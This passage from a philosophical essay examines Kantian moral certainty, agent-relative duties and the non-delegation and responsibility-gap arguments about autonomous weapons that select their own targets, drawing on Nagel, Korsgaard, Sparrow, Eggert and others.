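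Descartes' older idea of moral certainty may offer a standard for the facts. He called a belief morally certain if it was firm enough to guide conduct, even though it could in principle be false. His example, which Di Giulio retells, is someone who has never been to Rome but does not doubt that it is a city in Italy. Kant rejected this standard for moral principles, but a Kantian could adopt it for the facts to which the principles apply. It is much stricter than 95% certainty, which would leave a one in twenty chance that Rome is somewhere else. A soldier who watches a man load and fire a mortar could meet this standard, but a drone that classifies a man by the shape of what he is carrying probably could not.

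### Whose certainty counts

When the drone identifies a target, no person examines the case. The classifier might give a man a score of 0.97, but that does not mean any person is certain the identification is correct. The engineers can be certain of their test results, but neither they nor the commander has ever seen the man.

Sparrow distinguishes the view that the robot itself kills from the view that the people who order it into action kill by means of it. If the drone is only a means, the commander must be the one who is certain. But if the drone does the killing and has no conscience, nobody has met Kant's requirement.

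Kant's remarks about the clergy suggest how responsibility might work here. Kant says that a churchman who makes laypeople profess a doctrine must answer for the resulting abuses if he could never be wholly convinced of it himself. An officer who tells his crew that the system has confirmed a target may be doing something similar if he knows only that a number passed a threshold. Like the inquisitor's scripture, the number reached him through many people. Some labelled the training images, others chose the threshold, and others tested the software in a different place. Any of them could have introduced an error that the officer cannot see.

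According to Di Giulio, conscientiousness in Kant's sense means not letting outside guides settle one's moral choices. This can hardly forbid using instruments, since a doctor who trusts a thermometer still decides for herself whether to treat the patient. But whether a farmer who carries ammunition for one side counts as a combatant is partly a legal and moral question, and the people who labelled the training data may have already answered it. If they have, a commander who relies on the machine's classification without knowing their answer is treating strangers' moral opinion as a measurement.

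A defender could again reply that the commander answers only for her order, so she needs to be certain only about that. She would still have to know how many people live in the area, how the classifier performs in such places, and how many wrongful deaths to expect, and be sure that an order with those risks is permissible. As Knappik and Mayr read Kant, she may not give the order until she is sure.

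This seems a fair account of what a careful commander would do, but it leaves her certain only about an error rate. The man the drone attacks could still object that nobody had to be sure about him.

### Whether anyone could fight under this rule

An obvious objection is that no soldier is ever certain. A sentry at night sees a figure running towards him with something in its hands, and he has two seconds to decide. If he had to be certain before shooting, armies would have to stop fighting, with or without drones. The distinction between facts and permission partly answers this objection, because the sentry has to be certain only that he may shoot, not what the figure is carrying. But a conscientious sentry often won't be certain that he may shoot. A strict Kantian could accept that many ordinary attacks are therefore wrong. That position is consistent, but it counts against artillery and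 night patrols as much as against autonomous weapons. The laws of war are less strict. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires soldiers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, but it does not require them to be certain that an attack is permissible.

Kahn's more general objection is that the rule "would make it very difficult to get anything done". He grants that many wrongs are easy to rule out, such as shooting a classmate for taking one's usual seat. But in hard cases a conscientious person may never be sure, and Kahn suspects that Kant's confidence on this point is a moralist's illusion. The strictest wording he quotes comes from student notes of Kant's lectures, and Kahn warns in his book that such notes were often copied and altered. But the passage about the inquisitor, which Kant published himself, is nearly as strict.

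Kahn suggests that Kant might have accepted a middle course, in which a person who is unsure does whatever is more probably right. This standard is too weak for killing, since it would allow an attack as soon as the case for it was slightly better than the case against, though it may be sensible for most of life. A more promising reply is that the assurance a person needs depends on what is at stake. Kant asks whether the inquisitor was "strongly enough assured" to destroy a human being, which suggests that the inquisitor might have needed less to impose a small fine. If so, people could get on with most of their lives and still face a very strict standard before they killed anyone.

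The rule is also easier to follow when there is a safe alternative. The inquisitor can let the heretic live and wrong nobody. The officer who believed a mortar crew was in the farmhouse had no such alternative, because his own soldiers might die if he held fire. If attacking and waiting might both be wrong, a rule against doing anything that might be wrong seems to forbid both. Kant denies that duties can really conflict (6:224), so at least one course must be permissible, but the officer may not know which. A Kantian could argue that he should wait, because the duty not to kill innocent people is perfect and the duty to help others is not. That argument is less convincing for an officer whose job is to protect those particular soldiers. In practice he could have moved them, or sent a surveillance drone over the house. The loitering drone will not search for such alternatives unless someone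 has programmed it to, for example by having it report doubtful cases to the commander instead of attacking.

A machine may make fewer mistakes than a person, but that does not show that either is permitted to attack. Suppose a soldier looked at the same 1,000 people and was right about 90% of each group. He would pick out 18 combatants and 98 others, so only about 16% of his targets would be combatants, compared with 28% for the classifier. If someone has to make the identification, it could be negligent not to use the software. But an inquisitor who condemned fewer innocent people than his colleagues would still have lacked the certainty Kant requires. Fewer wrongful deaths can be a reason to delegate only if an attack with that margin of error is permissible.

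The commander could also use the classifier to limit attacks, allowing one only when both the soldier and the software identify the person as a combatant. If their errors were independent, about 78% of the people both identified as combatants would be combatants. This is far better than either could manage alone, but more than one in five would still be people the commander had no right to kill.

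## Duties that bind each agent personally

An army might buy better software to reduce the total number of people it wrongly kills. A soldier may share that aim and still think she has a more personal duty not to murder anyone herself. Philosophers now call such duties agent-relative. Kant did not have the term, and philosophers disagree about whether it fits his ethics.

Suppose a militia has occupied Marta's town, and two militiamen are each about to shoot a prisoner. They offer to let both prisoners go if Marta kills a baker who has harmed nobody and whom they would otherwise leave alone. She has good reason to think they will keep their word. By killing the baker, she would commit one murder and prevent the militiamen from committing two.

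### Common aims and personal aims

Marta should kill the baker if morality gives everyone the aim of minimizing the number of murders. If it instead gives each person the aim of not murdering, she should refuse, and each militiaman should put down his gun.

The philosopher Derek Parfit introduced the terms "agent-neutral" and "agent-relative" in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* explains that he called a moral theory agent-neutral if it gives everyone common aims, and agent-relative if it gives different people different aims. Thomas Nagel had drawn much the same distinction in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), calling reasons "objective" or "subjective", and he later adopted Parfit's terms. For Nagel, a reason is agent-relative if its general form must refer to the person who has it. Suppose a man has a reason to phone a friend.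 If the reason is only that the call will make someone happy, it is agent-neutral, because calling a stranger might do just as well. If the reason is that the call will make *his* friend happy, it is agent-relative.

The two duties about murder differ in the same way:

- Agent-neutral: each person x must see to it that there are as few murders as possible.
- Agent-relative: each person x must see to it that x does not murder.

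Both sentences mention x at the start because somebody has to carry out any duty, but only the agent-relative one mentions x again. Removing that later x changes the duty to one where each person must see to it that nobody murders, so Marta has to concern herself with the militiamen's murders as well as her own.

An agent-relative duty can bind everyone and be worded the same way for everyone, and it is not a matter of personal opinion. Egoism, the view that each person should pursue their own welfare, is agent-relative but applies to everybody. So the word "universal" in Kant's universal law formula does not show that his duties are agent-neutral.

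Calling the duty not to murder an aim is slightly misleading. If Marta's aim were to commit as few murders as possible in her lifetime, she would have to kill the baker whenever this would stop her from killing two people next year. Defenders of the duty usually mean that she may not murder now, whatever she might do later. She can promote that only by not murdering now, so the duty looks more like a limit on how she may pursue her aims. The American philosopher Robert Nozick called such limits "side-constraints".

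The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also gives an example that complicates the formal test: the principle that an action's being a violent assault is a reason not to do it. This principle is agent-neutral by Nagel's test because it does not refer back to the agent, except in the trivial sense that she must be able to perform the action. Yet it gives nobody a reason to reduce the number of assaults. The later x is therefore essential only when the duty tells people to see to something. The important point for Marta's case is that a duty not to murder does not turn into a duty to minimise murders, and most philosophers describe duties with this feature as agent-relative.

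### What Kant's texts support

The categorical imperative tests the maxims that a person herself proposes to act on. Marta can adopt or reject the maxim of killing a harmless man to stop other people from killing, but only the militiamen can give up theirs. In the *Metaphysics of Morals* (6:385–386) Kant names two ends that everyone has a duty to adopt, one's own perfection and the happiness of others. He denies that anyone can have a duty to perfect somebody else, because a person's perfection consists in setting his own ends according to his own idea of duty, which nobody can do for him. Both ends are defined in relation to the agent, as the words "own" and "others" show. So imperfect duties can be agent-relative too, and the distinction between perfect and imperfect duties is separate from the distinction between agent-relative and agent-neutral ones.

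Kant's most notorious example seems to point the same way. A murderer asks a man whether the friend he is pursuing is hiding in the man's house. In 1796 the French politician and author Benjamin Constant criticised a "German philosopher" for his view about lying. According to Wood (2012), in *On a supposed right to lie from philanthropy (1797)*, the apparent editor of a German translation reported that Constant meant Kant. Kant replied (8:425–430) that the man may not lie. He says that everyone has "the strictest duty to truthfulness in statements that he cannot avoid", even if it harms himself or others (quoted in Against Professional Philosophy's *A Theory of Human Dignity*, 2021).

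Kant separates what the man does from what happens afterwards. If he answers truthfully and the murderer finds the friend, Kant says an accident causes the harm, because the man was not free to choose whether to be truthful (8:428). But if he lies, and the friend has meanwhile slipped out and meets the murderer in the street, Kant thinks a court could rightly hold the liar responsible for the death (8:427).

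If Kant would not permit a lie to prevent a murder, he would hardly permit one murder to prevent two. But the example is better evidence of his verdict than of his reasons. *Bidding Farewell to Kant's Murderer at the Door* (Cambridge University Press, 2025) points out that Kant's essay belongs to the philosophy of law, not ethics. Kant argues there that lying threatens the possibility of contracts and so wrongs humanity in general, an argument the article calls "woefully inadequate philosophically". If truthfulness mattered only because it kept contracts possible, one lie that prevented a hundred others might serve that purpose better.

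Kant also discusses lying outside the essay. Timmermann observes that the duty not to lie remains Kant's prime example of a strict obligation across many works, although its scope and basis vary. A Kantian can also reject Kant's view of the murderer at the door and still think that Marta may not kill the baker, because the murderer is trying to use the householder's honesty to commit a crime, while the baker is not trying to use anyone.

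### A Kantian argument for killing the baker

The philosopher David Cummiskey argued in *Kantian Consequentialism* (1996) that Kant's own premises lead to consequentialism, the view that people should do whatever brings about the best outcome. His argument from the humanity formula runs roughly as follows:

1. Every rational being has unconditional value.
2. Anyone who recognises this value has reason to promote it, for example by protecting the lives and freedom of rational beings.
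3. No rational being has more of this value than any other.
4. Therefore anyone who cannot protect every rational being should protect as many as possible.

On this view Marta should kill the baker. She could not kill him merely to make a thousand people a little happier, because Cummiskey ranks what rational beings need in order to live and choose above happiness. But the baker's life does not rank above the lives of two other rational beings.

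Kant seems to reject the second step at 4:437, where he says that rational nature is an end that already exists, not one to bring about, and that we must think of it as something never to act against. But at 4:430 he says that everyone should also try to further others' ends, not just refrain from acting against humanity. A Kantian can accept both passages by saying that Marta must help the prisoners, but only in ways that do not violate her perfect duty to the baker.

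Cummiskey (2011), in *Korsgaard's Rejection of Consequentialism*, replies that the priority of perfect duties is "exactly what needs to be shown and not just assumed". This is a fair demand, and the universal law formula may not meet it. He argues that if everyone accepted a consequentialist principle, more good would come about, so universalizing the principle would not defeat its purpose. The same seems true of a maxim of killing one person whenever this will prevent two murders. If everybody acted on this maxim, a militia could have anyone killed by threatening two other people, so there might be more murders overall. But this objection depends on people making threats, and would not apply if Marta could save the prisoners only by killing the baker to create a distraction.

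The Kantian has a better answer in the humanity formula, but only if respecting humanity means more than preserving as many rational beings as possible. Dean (2000), in *Cummiskey's Kantian Consequentialism*, argues that Cummiskey relies on an un-Kantian idea of value, in which we can identify what has value before asking what a rational agent would choose. If Dean is right, Marta has to decide what treating each of the three men as an end permits, rather than start by counting their lives as three equal goods and then work out what she may do to save the larger number. Treating each man as an end might not permit saving the larger number.

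### Korsgaard on reasons people can share

Korsgaard (1993), in *The Reasons We Can Share*, also opposes consequentialism, but she denies that agent-relative reasons explain what is wrong with killing the baker. She mainly criticizes Nagel's later book *The View from Nowhere* (1986), which explains such duties by a person's special relation to her own actions. Nagel compares agent-relative reasons to an ambition to climb Kilimanjaro, which gives the climber a reason to go but nobody else a reason to help. If the climber stays at home, other people have no grounds for complaint. Korsgaard argues that if the duty not to kill were personal in this way, the victim would have no grounds for complaint either. The baker might notice that Marta was acting against her reasons, but she could tell him it was none of his business.

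This cannot be right, so Korsgaard concludes that the reason must belong to both of them. She calls such reasons intersubjective because they arise from relations between people. In her view, morality is about how people should relate to one another, not what they should bring about.

Korsgaard develops this view with a case from the British philosopher Bernard Williams. A visitor called Jim comes upon soldiers about to shoot twenty captives. Their captain offers to free nineteen if Jim shoots one himself. Korsgaard does not think we can add up harms to different people, because the total is not bad for anyone. But she sees that refusing to add does not explain why Jim should hesitate. If the death of the captive Jim would shoot is equally bad whoever fires, Jim might as well toss a coin.

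Jim has to consider how he would be treating that captive. Following Kant, Korsgaard says that treating a person in a way he could not possibly consent to is treating him as a mere means. She therefore thinks Jim should find out, if he can, what the captives want. If the oldest steps forward and asks Jim to shoot him, doing so becomes easier to defend, though still terrible, but if the captives are pacifists who would rather die than ask an innocent man to kill, refusing becomes easier to defend. The baker has agreed to nothing, and unlike the captives, he will live if Marta refuses.

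Even so, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Korsgaard sometimes confuses whether a reason refers back to the agent with whether it is the agent's private property. Only the borrower has to repay a debt, for example, but the lender can still demand the money. Similarly, Marta's duty can concern her own conduct even though the baker can hold her to it. Korsgaard gives a good reason not to treat the duty as Marta's private concern, but it can still be agent-relative in the formal sense.

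Cummiskey points out that shared reasons do not clearly exclude consequentialism either. The prisoners could ask why Marta shares the baker's reason to live but not theirs. To answer them, Korsgaard has to rely on the difference between failing to save someone and using someone, so her argument depends mostly on that difference.

Michael Ridge and others have explored whether Kantian prohibitions could follow from an aim that everyone shares. Suppose everyone aims for people to have good wills, and each person must above all rule out the worst outcome, in which everyone has a bad will. Marta can rule it out by keeping her own will good, but she cannot fully control the militiamen's wills. She should therefore refuse to kill the baker, even though she shares her aim with everyone else. This argument is ingenious, but its explanation of why the killing would be wrong leaves out what she would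 do to the baker.

### Whether refusing is irrational or self-indulgent

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler thought duties of this kind have "an apparent air of irrationality". If murder is bad, fewer murders must be better, and it seems odd for a rule against murder to forbid the one act that would reduce the number of murders. In *The View from Nowhere*, Nagel asks how there can be a reason not to twist someone's arm that is not equally a reason to stop another person from twisting it. Critics also complain that someone like Marta lets two people die to keep her own hands clean.

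Nagel (1972) had already answered the complaint about clean hands in *War and Massacre*. He argues that a wish to stay pure cannot be what makes murder wrong, because murder could make Marta impure only if it were already wrong. And if killing the baker were justified, she would not lose her integrity by doing it. Utilitarians, who want people to bring about as much good as possible, also require moral purity in this sense, because they expect everyone to do what is right. Nagel's answer seems right about the duty itself. Some people may still refuse to kill out of vanity, but, as with Kant's merchant, that is a fault in their motives and does not make their refusal wrong.

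The charge of irrationality needs a separate answer, because a duty could be unselfish and still make no sense. A Kantian can reject the idea that murder is wrong because it is a bad kind of event that everyone should help make rarer. Nozick, whom Korsgaard cites here, traced the puzzlement to the assumption that whatever matters morally must be a goal to pursue. Killing the baker would wrong him, and saving the prisoners would not undo that wrong. The prisoners also have a right not to be murdered, but the militiamen would be the ones violating it. The prisoners can ask Marta to plead for them, hide them or fight for them if she can, but they cannot ask her to kill the baker.

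Korsgaard adds that how someone prevents a wrong matters as much as whether she prevents it. In one example, a person lies so that three other people will tell the truth. Fewer lies are told, but the liar treats the others as inferior creatures whose behaviour she has to manage. If Marta instead persuaded the militiamen not to shoot, she would give them reasons and leave the decision to them.

This reply shows that the duty is coherent, but not that it is correct. A consequentialist can accept that killing the baker would wrong him and still think that two deaths matter more. The two sides then disagree about whether wronging someone is one bad thing to weigh against others, and pointing out that the duty permits more murders does not settle that question. The reply is also harder to accept if the militia is holding two thousand prisoners instead of two.

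### Murder and killing in war

Nagel wrote *War and Massacre* during the Vietnam War, before the term "agent-relative" existed. He calls his position absolutism, which gives priority to what a person is doing, while utilitarianism gives priority to what will happen. An absolutist may not commit murder whatever the cost, but she does not have to stop other people's murders by every possible means.

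Absolutism permits some killing in war but forbids murder, by which Nagel means deliberately killing harmless people, such as civilians, prisoners and medical staff. On this account a soldier may shoot an unwilling conscript driving a tank towards him, but not an enemy hairdresser who supports her government's crimes. He may also fire at a man throwing grenades at his position, but he may not shoot the man's wife and children to distract him, even if he could then capture the man alive. They pose no threat, so he would be using them to get at someone who does.

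A rule against doing anything that results in an innocent death would be impossible to follow. A doctor who has enough medicine for only one of two patients cannot prevent both deaths. Catholic moral theology handles such cases with the doctrine of double effect, which forbids killing innocent people as an end or a means but sometimes allows an act that the agent foresees will kill them as a side effect. Nagel finds the doctrine useful but not always clear. As with Singh's maxims, the verdict can depend on how someone describes the act. Suppose an air force bombs a village of a hundred people because it believes twenty of them are guerrillas. A critic could say it killed everyone as a means of killing the guerrillas, while the air force could say it bombed the guerrillas' location and the other deaths were a side effect.

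Nagel therefore returns to the ordinary distinction between what we do to people and what merely happens to them because of what we do. He thinks that whoever bombs the village clearly kills the civilians in it, while the doctor does not kill the patient who goes without medicine. These judgements are plausible, but he admits that the distinction needs clarifying. He also wonders whether modern war is too impersonal and large-scale to be acceptable at all, in which case absolutism would in practice mean pacifism. He does not pursue the idea, partly because he doubts that a technology dictates how people use it.

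Nagel is less confident than Kant that there is always a right course of action. He thinks that in an extreme case someone may have no choice but to do something terrible, and still be unable to justify it. If Marta faced two thousand deaths, she might do wrong whatever she chose. Nagel's view is probably closer to how such a choice would feel, but he recognises that it conflicts with the principle that people can always do what they ought to do.

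If a soldier's use of a weapon counts as murder, it does not become permissible just because other soldiers would have murdered more people. That follows from the duty being agent-relative, but the duty does not by itself determine which deaths count as someone's own killings. Without an answer to that, it could even encourage people to delegate, since someone required only not to murder anyone herself might have a machine do it and claim to have kept her duty. Marta plainly could not excuse herself by fixing a gun on the baker, setting a timer and leaving the room, because the shot would still be hers. It is harder to say whose killing it would be if she left behind a weapon that selected its own targets.

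## Who kills when a machine selects the target

Suppose the commander's drone kills a man she has never seen. Her duty not to murder anyone gives her little guidance until she knows whether this killing is hers. Many critics of autonomous weapons also think that somebody has to judge a killing permissible before it happens, and that a machine cannot do this on a person's behalf. Kant never argued this, but a critic can build the argument from what he says about duty and conscience:

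1. Killing someone in war is permissible only if someone bound by duty has judged that it is.
2. That person has to make the judgement personally. It is not enough for something else to produce the same answer.
3. Duty does not bind a machine, so whatever the machine does when it selects a target is not such a judgement.
4. A commander who leaves the selection to a machine does not make the judgement, and nobody else makes it.
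5. Therefore the killings that follow are impermissible.

This non-delegation argument applies even if the drone makes no mistakes. If the drone attacked only men who were firing mortars at the commander's troops, nobody would have made the judgment that killing them was permissible.

### Delegating a task and discharging a duty

People often do their duty by getting someone or something else to act. A woman who owes tax can leave the return to an accountant or a computer program, and she has done her duty once the right amount arrives. But a juror who sends her brother to hear the witnesses and votes as he tells her has not done hers, even if he is a better judge of character, because her duty was to weigh the evidence herself.

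In the non-delegation argument, the commander is like the juror. A defender of the drone can reply that the commander is more like the taxpayer. Soldiers owe it to civilians not to attack them, and if the drone attacks no civilians, the commander has done all she owed. The critic can point to the farmhouse, where bombing on a hunch would have been wrong whoever turned out to be inside. But the risk made it wrong, and using a well-tested drone might carry a much smaller risk. The critic still has to explain why a personal judgement matters when the risk is low.

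Commanders have always left decisions about killing to other people. When a commander orders a lieutenant to clear a street, she does not know whom his platoon will shoot. But the lieutenant and his soldiers have the same duty she does, so each of them has to judge before firing. If she instead sends a drone that selects its own targets, nobody in the street has to judge before it fires.

Filler, in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, compares automated systems with a ship at sea. The American navy will remove a captain from command after a negligent collision even if she was asleep, because delegating the watch does not relieve her of responsibility for the ship. Filler thinks the same is true of commanders who delegate to machines. That seems right about who must answer for the result, but while the captain slept, an officer on the bridge was judging how close the other ship was, and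 he had a duty to do it properly.

### Whether a robot is like a deputy

In *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality*, MacIntosh (2016) argues that the difference between the lieutenant and the drone matters much less. In both cases the commander deputises an agent she does not directly control, and law and morality already have ways to regulate that. He adds that people divide moral labour. Legislators make laws, police officers arrest people and judges sentence them, and none of them has to be able to do the others' jobs. A machine would therefore need only enough moral competence for one role, and it would only have to do as well as the fallible people who fill that role now. He describes officials who follow checklists, for example when deciding whether to admit refugees, as "very slow cogs" in a machine that others designed.

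MacIntosh holds that control by morality matters more than control by human beings. He imagines a state that wants to arm one side in a civil war but fears that its ally will use the weapons to take revenge for old religious conflicts. The state might do better to send autonomous weapons that it has programmed itself. Its programmers could work without the pressure of battle, and colleagues and outside groups could check their work for bias.

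This challenges the claim that nobody makes the judgement, because the programmers seem to have made it in advance. But the official with the checklist is a doubtful example for MacIntosh. The official still has duties while he works through the list, and we can blame him if he sends a refugee back to her death because it had no box for her situation.

MacIntosh's conditions, which he bases on Kant, also count against treating the drone as a deputy. He would let a device choose its own behaviour only if it could do the right things for the right reasons, at least in the settings where it works. He would hold the device accountable, instead of its makers or users, only if it could set its own ends. A full moral agent would also have to justify its choices, learn from its moral mistakes and, he thinks, probably care whether it achieved its ends. The drone does none of this, so by these standards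 the commander has not deputised anyone and remains accountable for what the drone does.

### The instrument-or-agent dilemma

The non-delegation argument also faces a difficulty about what the drone is. If it is only an instrument, like a rifle, the commander kills everyone it kills. Her duty binds her as fully as if she had fired the shots, and she has delegated nothing, because an instrument cannot take over a decision. If the drone does decide, she has handed the decision to something that has no duties, so no agent bound by duty has made it. The critic therefore seems to need the drone to have enough agency to take over her decision but too little to have duties.

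In his 2016 article, Sparrow concedes that the strongest argument against these weapons, which concerns respect for the enemy, depends on seeing the robot itself as doing the killing. He finds this problematic unless the robot is a real moral agent. But he also thinks that the more defenders praise a weapon for making complex decisions without human input, the harder it is to believe that it merely carries out the intentions of whoever launched it.

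Making the weapon more of an agent would do little to strengthen the case for it. In *Why Autonomous Agents Should Not Be Built for War*, Zárdai (2023) argues that machines cannot be responsible unless they have capacities very like ours, and so machines without them should not decide whom to kill. Zárdai grants that machines with those capacities could be responsible, but argues that it would be cruel to create beings that understand value and then send them to kill and be killed. The argument resembles Tonkens's dilemma about building a Kantian machine, but does not require free will in Kant's sense.

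*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* calls the assumptions behind two well-known arguments against autonomous weapons incoherent. But a guard dog chooses whom to bite, and nobody thinks it has duties, so it may be coherent to say that a weapon makes decisions for which it could never be responsible. If a man lets a vicious dog loose in a crowded park, the dog picks the victim, but the man is to blame whether we describe the dog as his instrument or as an animal that made a choice.

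The critic can therefore accept that the commander does the killing and still object that she kills people without judging whether she may kill them, like someone who fires into a crowd with his eyes shut. The gunman is at fault even though he has not delegated his decision to the bullets. On this version of the argument, calling the drone an instrument makes matters worse for the commander, because every wrongful death it causes becomes her own killing. The defender now has to show that the commander did judge these killings, at least in general terms.

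### Judging a class of people

When she activated the drone, the commander did judge that attacking the combatants in the area was permissible. The critic replies that she willed only the deaths of a class of people, and that nobody judged whether a particular man belonged to it.

As it stands, this reply would also rule out ordinary artillery fire, because an officer who shells a trench does not examine each soldier's case. Sparrow gives the example of a missile officer who fires at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away and almost certainly does not know whom he will kill. If these officers may attack, a person does not have to consider each victim separately.

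Mines are closer to the drone. When soldiers bury a mine, its victim is undetermined, not just unknown to them. Sparrow points out that people who accept such weapons cannot reject autonomous weapons just because the victim is indeterminate. He also notes that many people are uneasy about mines, so the comparison might turn them against both. But mines are open to other objections, since they cannot tell a soldier from a child and may still explode years after the war. An anti-tank mine in a fenced field is much easier to defend while the battle lasts, even though nobody judges each tank crew.

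Who applies the description matters more. The artillery officer applies the description "enemy soldiers" to the people in that trench, perhaps after watching them fire from it. The commander chooses the description "combatants" but leaves the drone to apply it. For Kant, applying a description is also a matter of judgement. In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (A132–133/B171–172), he calls judgement the power to tell whether something falls under a rule, and he says that more rules cannot replace it, because applying them would also require judgement.

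Sometimes applying a description takes little more than measurement. Sparrow accepts that software can already distinguish military from civilian targets fairly reliably in some settings, such as air combat and attacks on tanks. If an admiral has good reason to believe that every submarine in a closed stretch of sea is an enemy warship, and her weapon only detects submarines, she has already made nearly every judgement that matters herself. Even there, he says, a machine may not recognise a ship so badly damaged that its whole crew is struggling to keep it afloat. In a town, the machine has to tell a wounded soldier from one lying in ambush, and a fighter from a farmer who carries a rifle because men there usually do.

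The non-delegation argument has less force at sea than in a town. It is plausible where deciding whether something fits the target description is a moral question, because the commander has then not made the whole moral judgement. If the argument required a separate judgement about every victim, it would also forbid ordinary artillery, and a critic of autonomous weapons who relied on it would have to accept that consequence.

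### Acting for the right reasons

*Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (Purves, Jenkins and Strawser, 2015) gives two arguments that do not depend on how many mistakes a machine makes. One is that no set of rules can capture moral judgement, so nobody can program it. This fits the difficulty Singh raises about turning a real situation into a maxim. The argument is weaker against machines that learn from examples, since their designers do not have to write the rules down.

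Purves and colleagues' other argument would apply even to a machine that always gave the right answer. Its central example, which Dombrovszki (2021) reproduces in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*, is a sociopath who joins the army of a country defending itself against invasion. He takes no pleasure in hurting people, but he does not count harm to others as a reason to avoid an act. He likes following orders, and he kills scores of enemy soldiers without breaking any of the rules of war. Purves and colleagues expect readers to find something wrong with sending him. If so, they argue, it is also wrong to send an autonomous weapon, which cannot act for moral reasons either.

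They support this with a principle from just war theory, the traditional account of when and how people may fight. The principle requires a state to go to war for the right reasons, and they extend it to every life-and-death decision during the war. They accept that armies will sometimes recruit a sociopath by accident, but think a policy of sending many of them would be much worse.

Dombrovszki replies that the people who give the orders need the right intention, but the soldiers who carry them out may not need it. He also thinks that armies want a machine to be like the sociopath in the comparison, following directions without feeling. He asks why the argument would not also rule out driverless cars, which may have to choose whom to hit in an accident. Purves and colleagues answer that cars serve a peaceful purpose and that such choices rarely arise, but they are willing to accept that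 their argument covers cars too.

A Kantian has a further reason for doubt, since the sociopath, if he keeps the rules, may be like Kant's merchant, whose conduct lacked moral worth but was not wrong. Readers may recoil from him because they fear what he would do under a less scrupulous commander, even though the example doesn't include one. If the drone is an instrument, it also seems a mistake to look for its reasons instead of assessing the commander's, which may be good.

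Purves and colleagues claim to have found a real reason against autonomous weapons, but they do not call for an absolute ban, because a large enough reduction in mistakes could outweigh that reason. They accept that their argument has an odd consequence for landmines. A mine that could recognise and spare civilians would face an objection that an ordinary mine does not, because only the first chooses whom to kill. They still think the mine that spares civilians could be the better weapon overall.

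### The responsibility gap

Sparrow (2007) argues in *Killer Robots* that a war is just only if we can justly hold someone responsible for the deaths in it. Suppose an autonomous weapon destroys a village of civilians for its own reasons, and those reasons do not justify the attack. A human who did this would face trial for a war crime. Sparrow considers the people who might be held responsible for the machine's attack and rejects each of them.

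The programmers meant to build a machine that makes its own choices, and if it learns, they may not be able to predict those choices. Dombrovszki adds that programmers usually work in teams, and that someone who wrote code for a car may not know it has ended up in a weapon. The commander may know even less about how the machine will behave, so it seems unfair to punish her for what she could not foresee. Punishing the machine seems pointless. Writers now call this difficulty in assigning blame the responsibility gap. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* proposes that engineers should want military robots to recognise human blame and respond to it, since even good robots will make mistakes. But a robot could correct its behaviour after criticism, much as Arkin's software does, without deserving the criticism.

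Schieman thinks existing moral ideas about war are enough to decide who is to blame, because the weapon is a tool that deserves neither praise nor blame. This seems right in many cases. A commander who knows that her weapon might attack a village and sends it anyway is reckless, and one who ought to have known is negligent. In both cases, her inability to predict what the weapon will do is a reason to blame her for using it. A gap in responsibility remains only if she took every reasonable care and the weapon still did something nobody could have expected. Any resulting deaths may be accidents, like those caused by a well-maintained missile that fails in flight.

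Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that someone of high enough standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever the machine does. This could ensure that somebody resigns or pays compensation, but it would not settle imputation in Kant's sense, which depends on who was the author of the act. If a father volunteers to pay for a window his son broke, the son is still the one who broke it.

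Müller claims in *Autonomous Killer Robots Are Probably Good News* that such weapons would make it easier to hold people accountable for war crimes. More recently, Filler agrees that automated systems can keep better records than people do, but he distinguishes being able to trace a decision from having someone who must answer for it. He thinks any gap in responsibility comes from institutions' choices. When a commander authorises attacks on certain categories of target within set limits, and the weapon stays within them, she has only "delegated execution". She gives up her responsibility in a worse way if she treats the machine's output as an order. Filler thinks it is wrong to use a system in a setting where nobody can understand how it will behave.

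This is a good answer to who should face an inquiry, but it doesn't answer the non-delegation argument, because someone can be fully responsible for a killing that nobody judged. There is no responsibility gap, for example, when a man fires into a crowd with his eyes shut. Filler's phrase also assumes that the commander settled everything important in advance, which is much truer when the targets are submarines than when they are farmers with rifles.

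Sparrow says in the 2016 article that his argument about responsibility probably depends on a richer kind of machine autonomy than he now assumes. He expects that at least some planned weapons will have no agency and will simply transmit their users' intentions.

### Rights without a wrongdoer

The philosopher Linda Eggert asks what happens if some harms cannot be traced to a person. She calls the delegation of decisions about whether and whom to harm "autonomised harming". Usually, someone who violates a person's right not to be killed breaches a duty. If the machine has no duties and no human breached one, it seems nobody violated the victim's rights.

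Eggert considers three responses to this problem. The first is to treat the death as bad luck, as if lightning had struck the victim, but she thinks this takes too little account of people's rights. The second is to follow the philosopher Judith Thomson, who held that something can violate a right without being a moral agent. Critics answered that a falling boulder cannot violate anyone's rights, and Eggert doubts that machines differ enough from boulders to escape the objection. The third is to make the machine behave as though it had duties. She replies that a moral agent must be able to see what matters morally, reason about it and want to get it right. She thinks people owe it to one another to entrust moral judgements only to agents that can want to get them right.

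That duty would support the non-delegation argument without relying on Kant's theory of freedom. Its scope is unclear, though, and Eggert leaves open exactly when the ability matters. The duty applies much more plausibly to killing than to sorting recycling, which people don't object to leaving to machines. But the submarine example suggests that some targeting decisions leave little for an agent with that ability to notice.

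Eggert also worries that delegation could make a wrong act permissible. Many people think it wrong to push a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five others. Suppose it is wrong partly because the person who pushes him uses him as a means. A robot that pushed him might then do nothing wrong, and someone could avoid the prohibition by putting a robot on the bridge. Eggert suggests focusing on the victim's rights instead. A Kantian can also reply that anyone who puts the robot there to have the man pushed uses him as a means, just as she would if she pushed him herself.

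### Five deaths or two

These arguments are hardest to defend when the machine would wrongly kill fewer people than soldiers would. Suppose the commander has to drive a militia out of a village of 1,000 people. From long experience, she expects that a human unit would wrongly kill five villagers and an autonomous weapon would wrongly kill two. Either would defeat the militia without the loss of any of her soldiers.

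On the agent-neutral view that everyone should minimise wrongful deaths, she should send the machine. Müller thinks such weapons would probably reduce human suffering overall, and if he is right, this view supports using them generally. If everyone's aim is instead to minimise murders, the result is stranger. The machine cannot murder anyone, because duty does not bind it, so it might remain the better choice even if it killed seven villagers. An agent-neutral theorist should therefore count wrongful deaths, whoever or whatever causes them.

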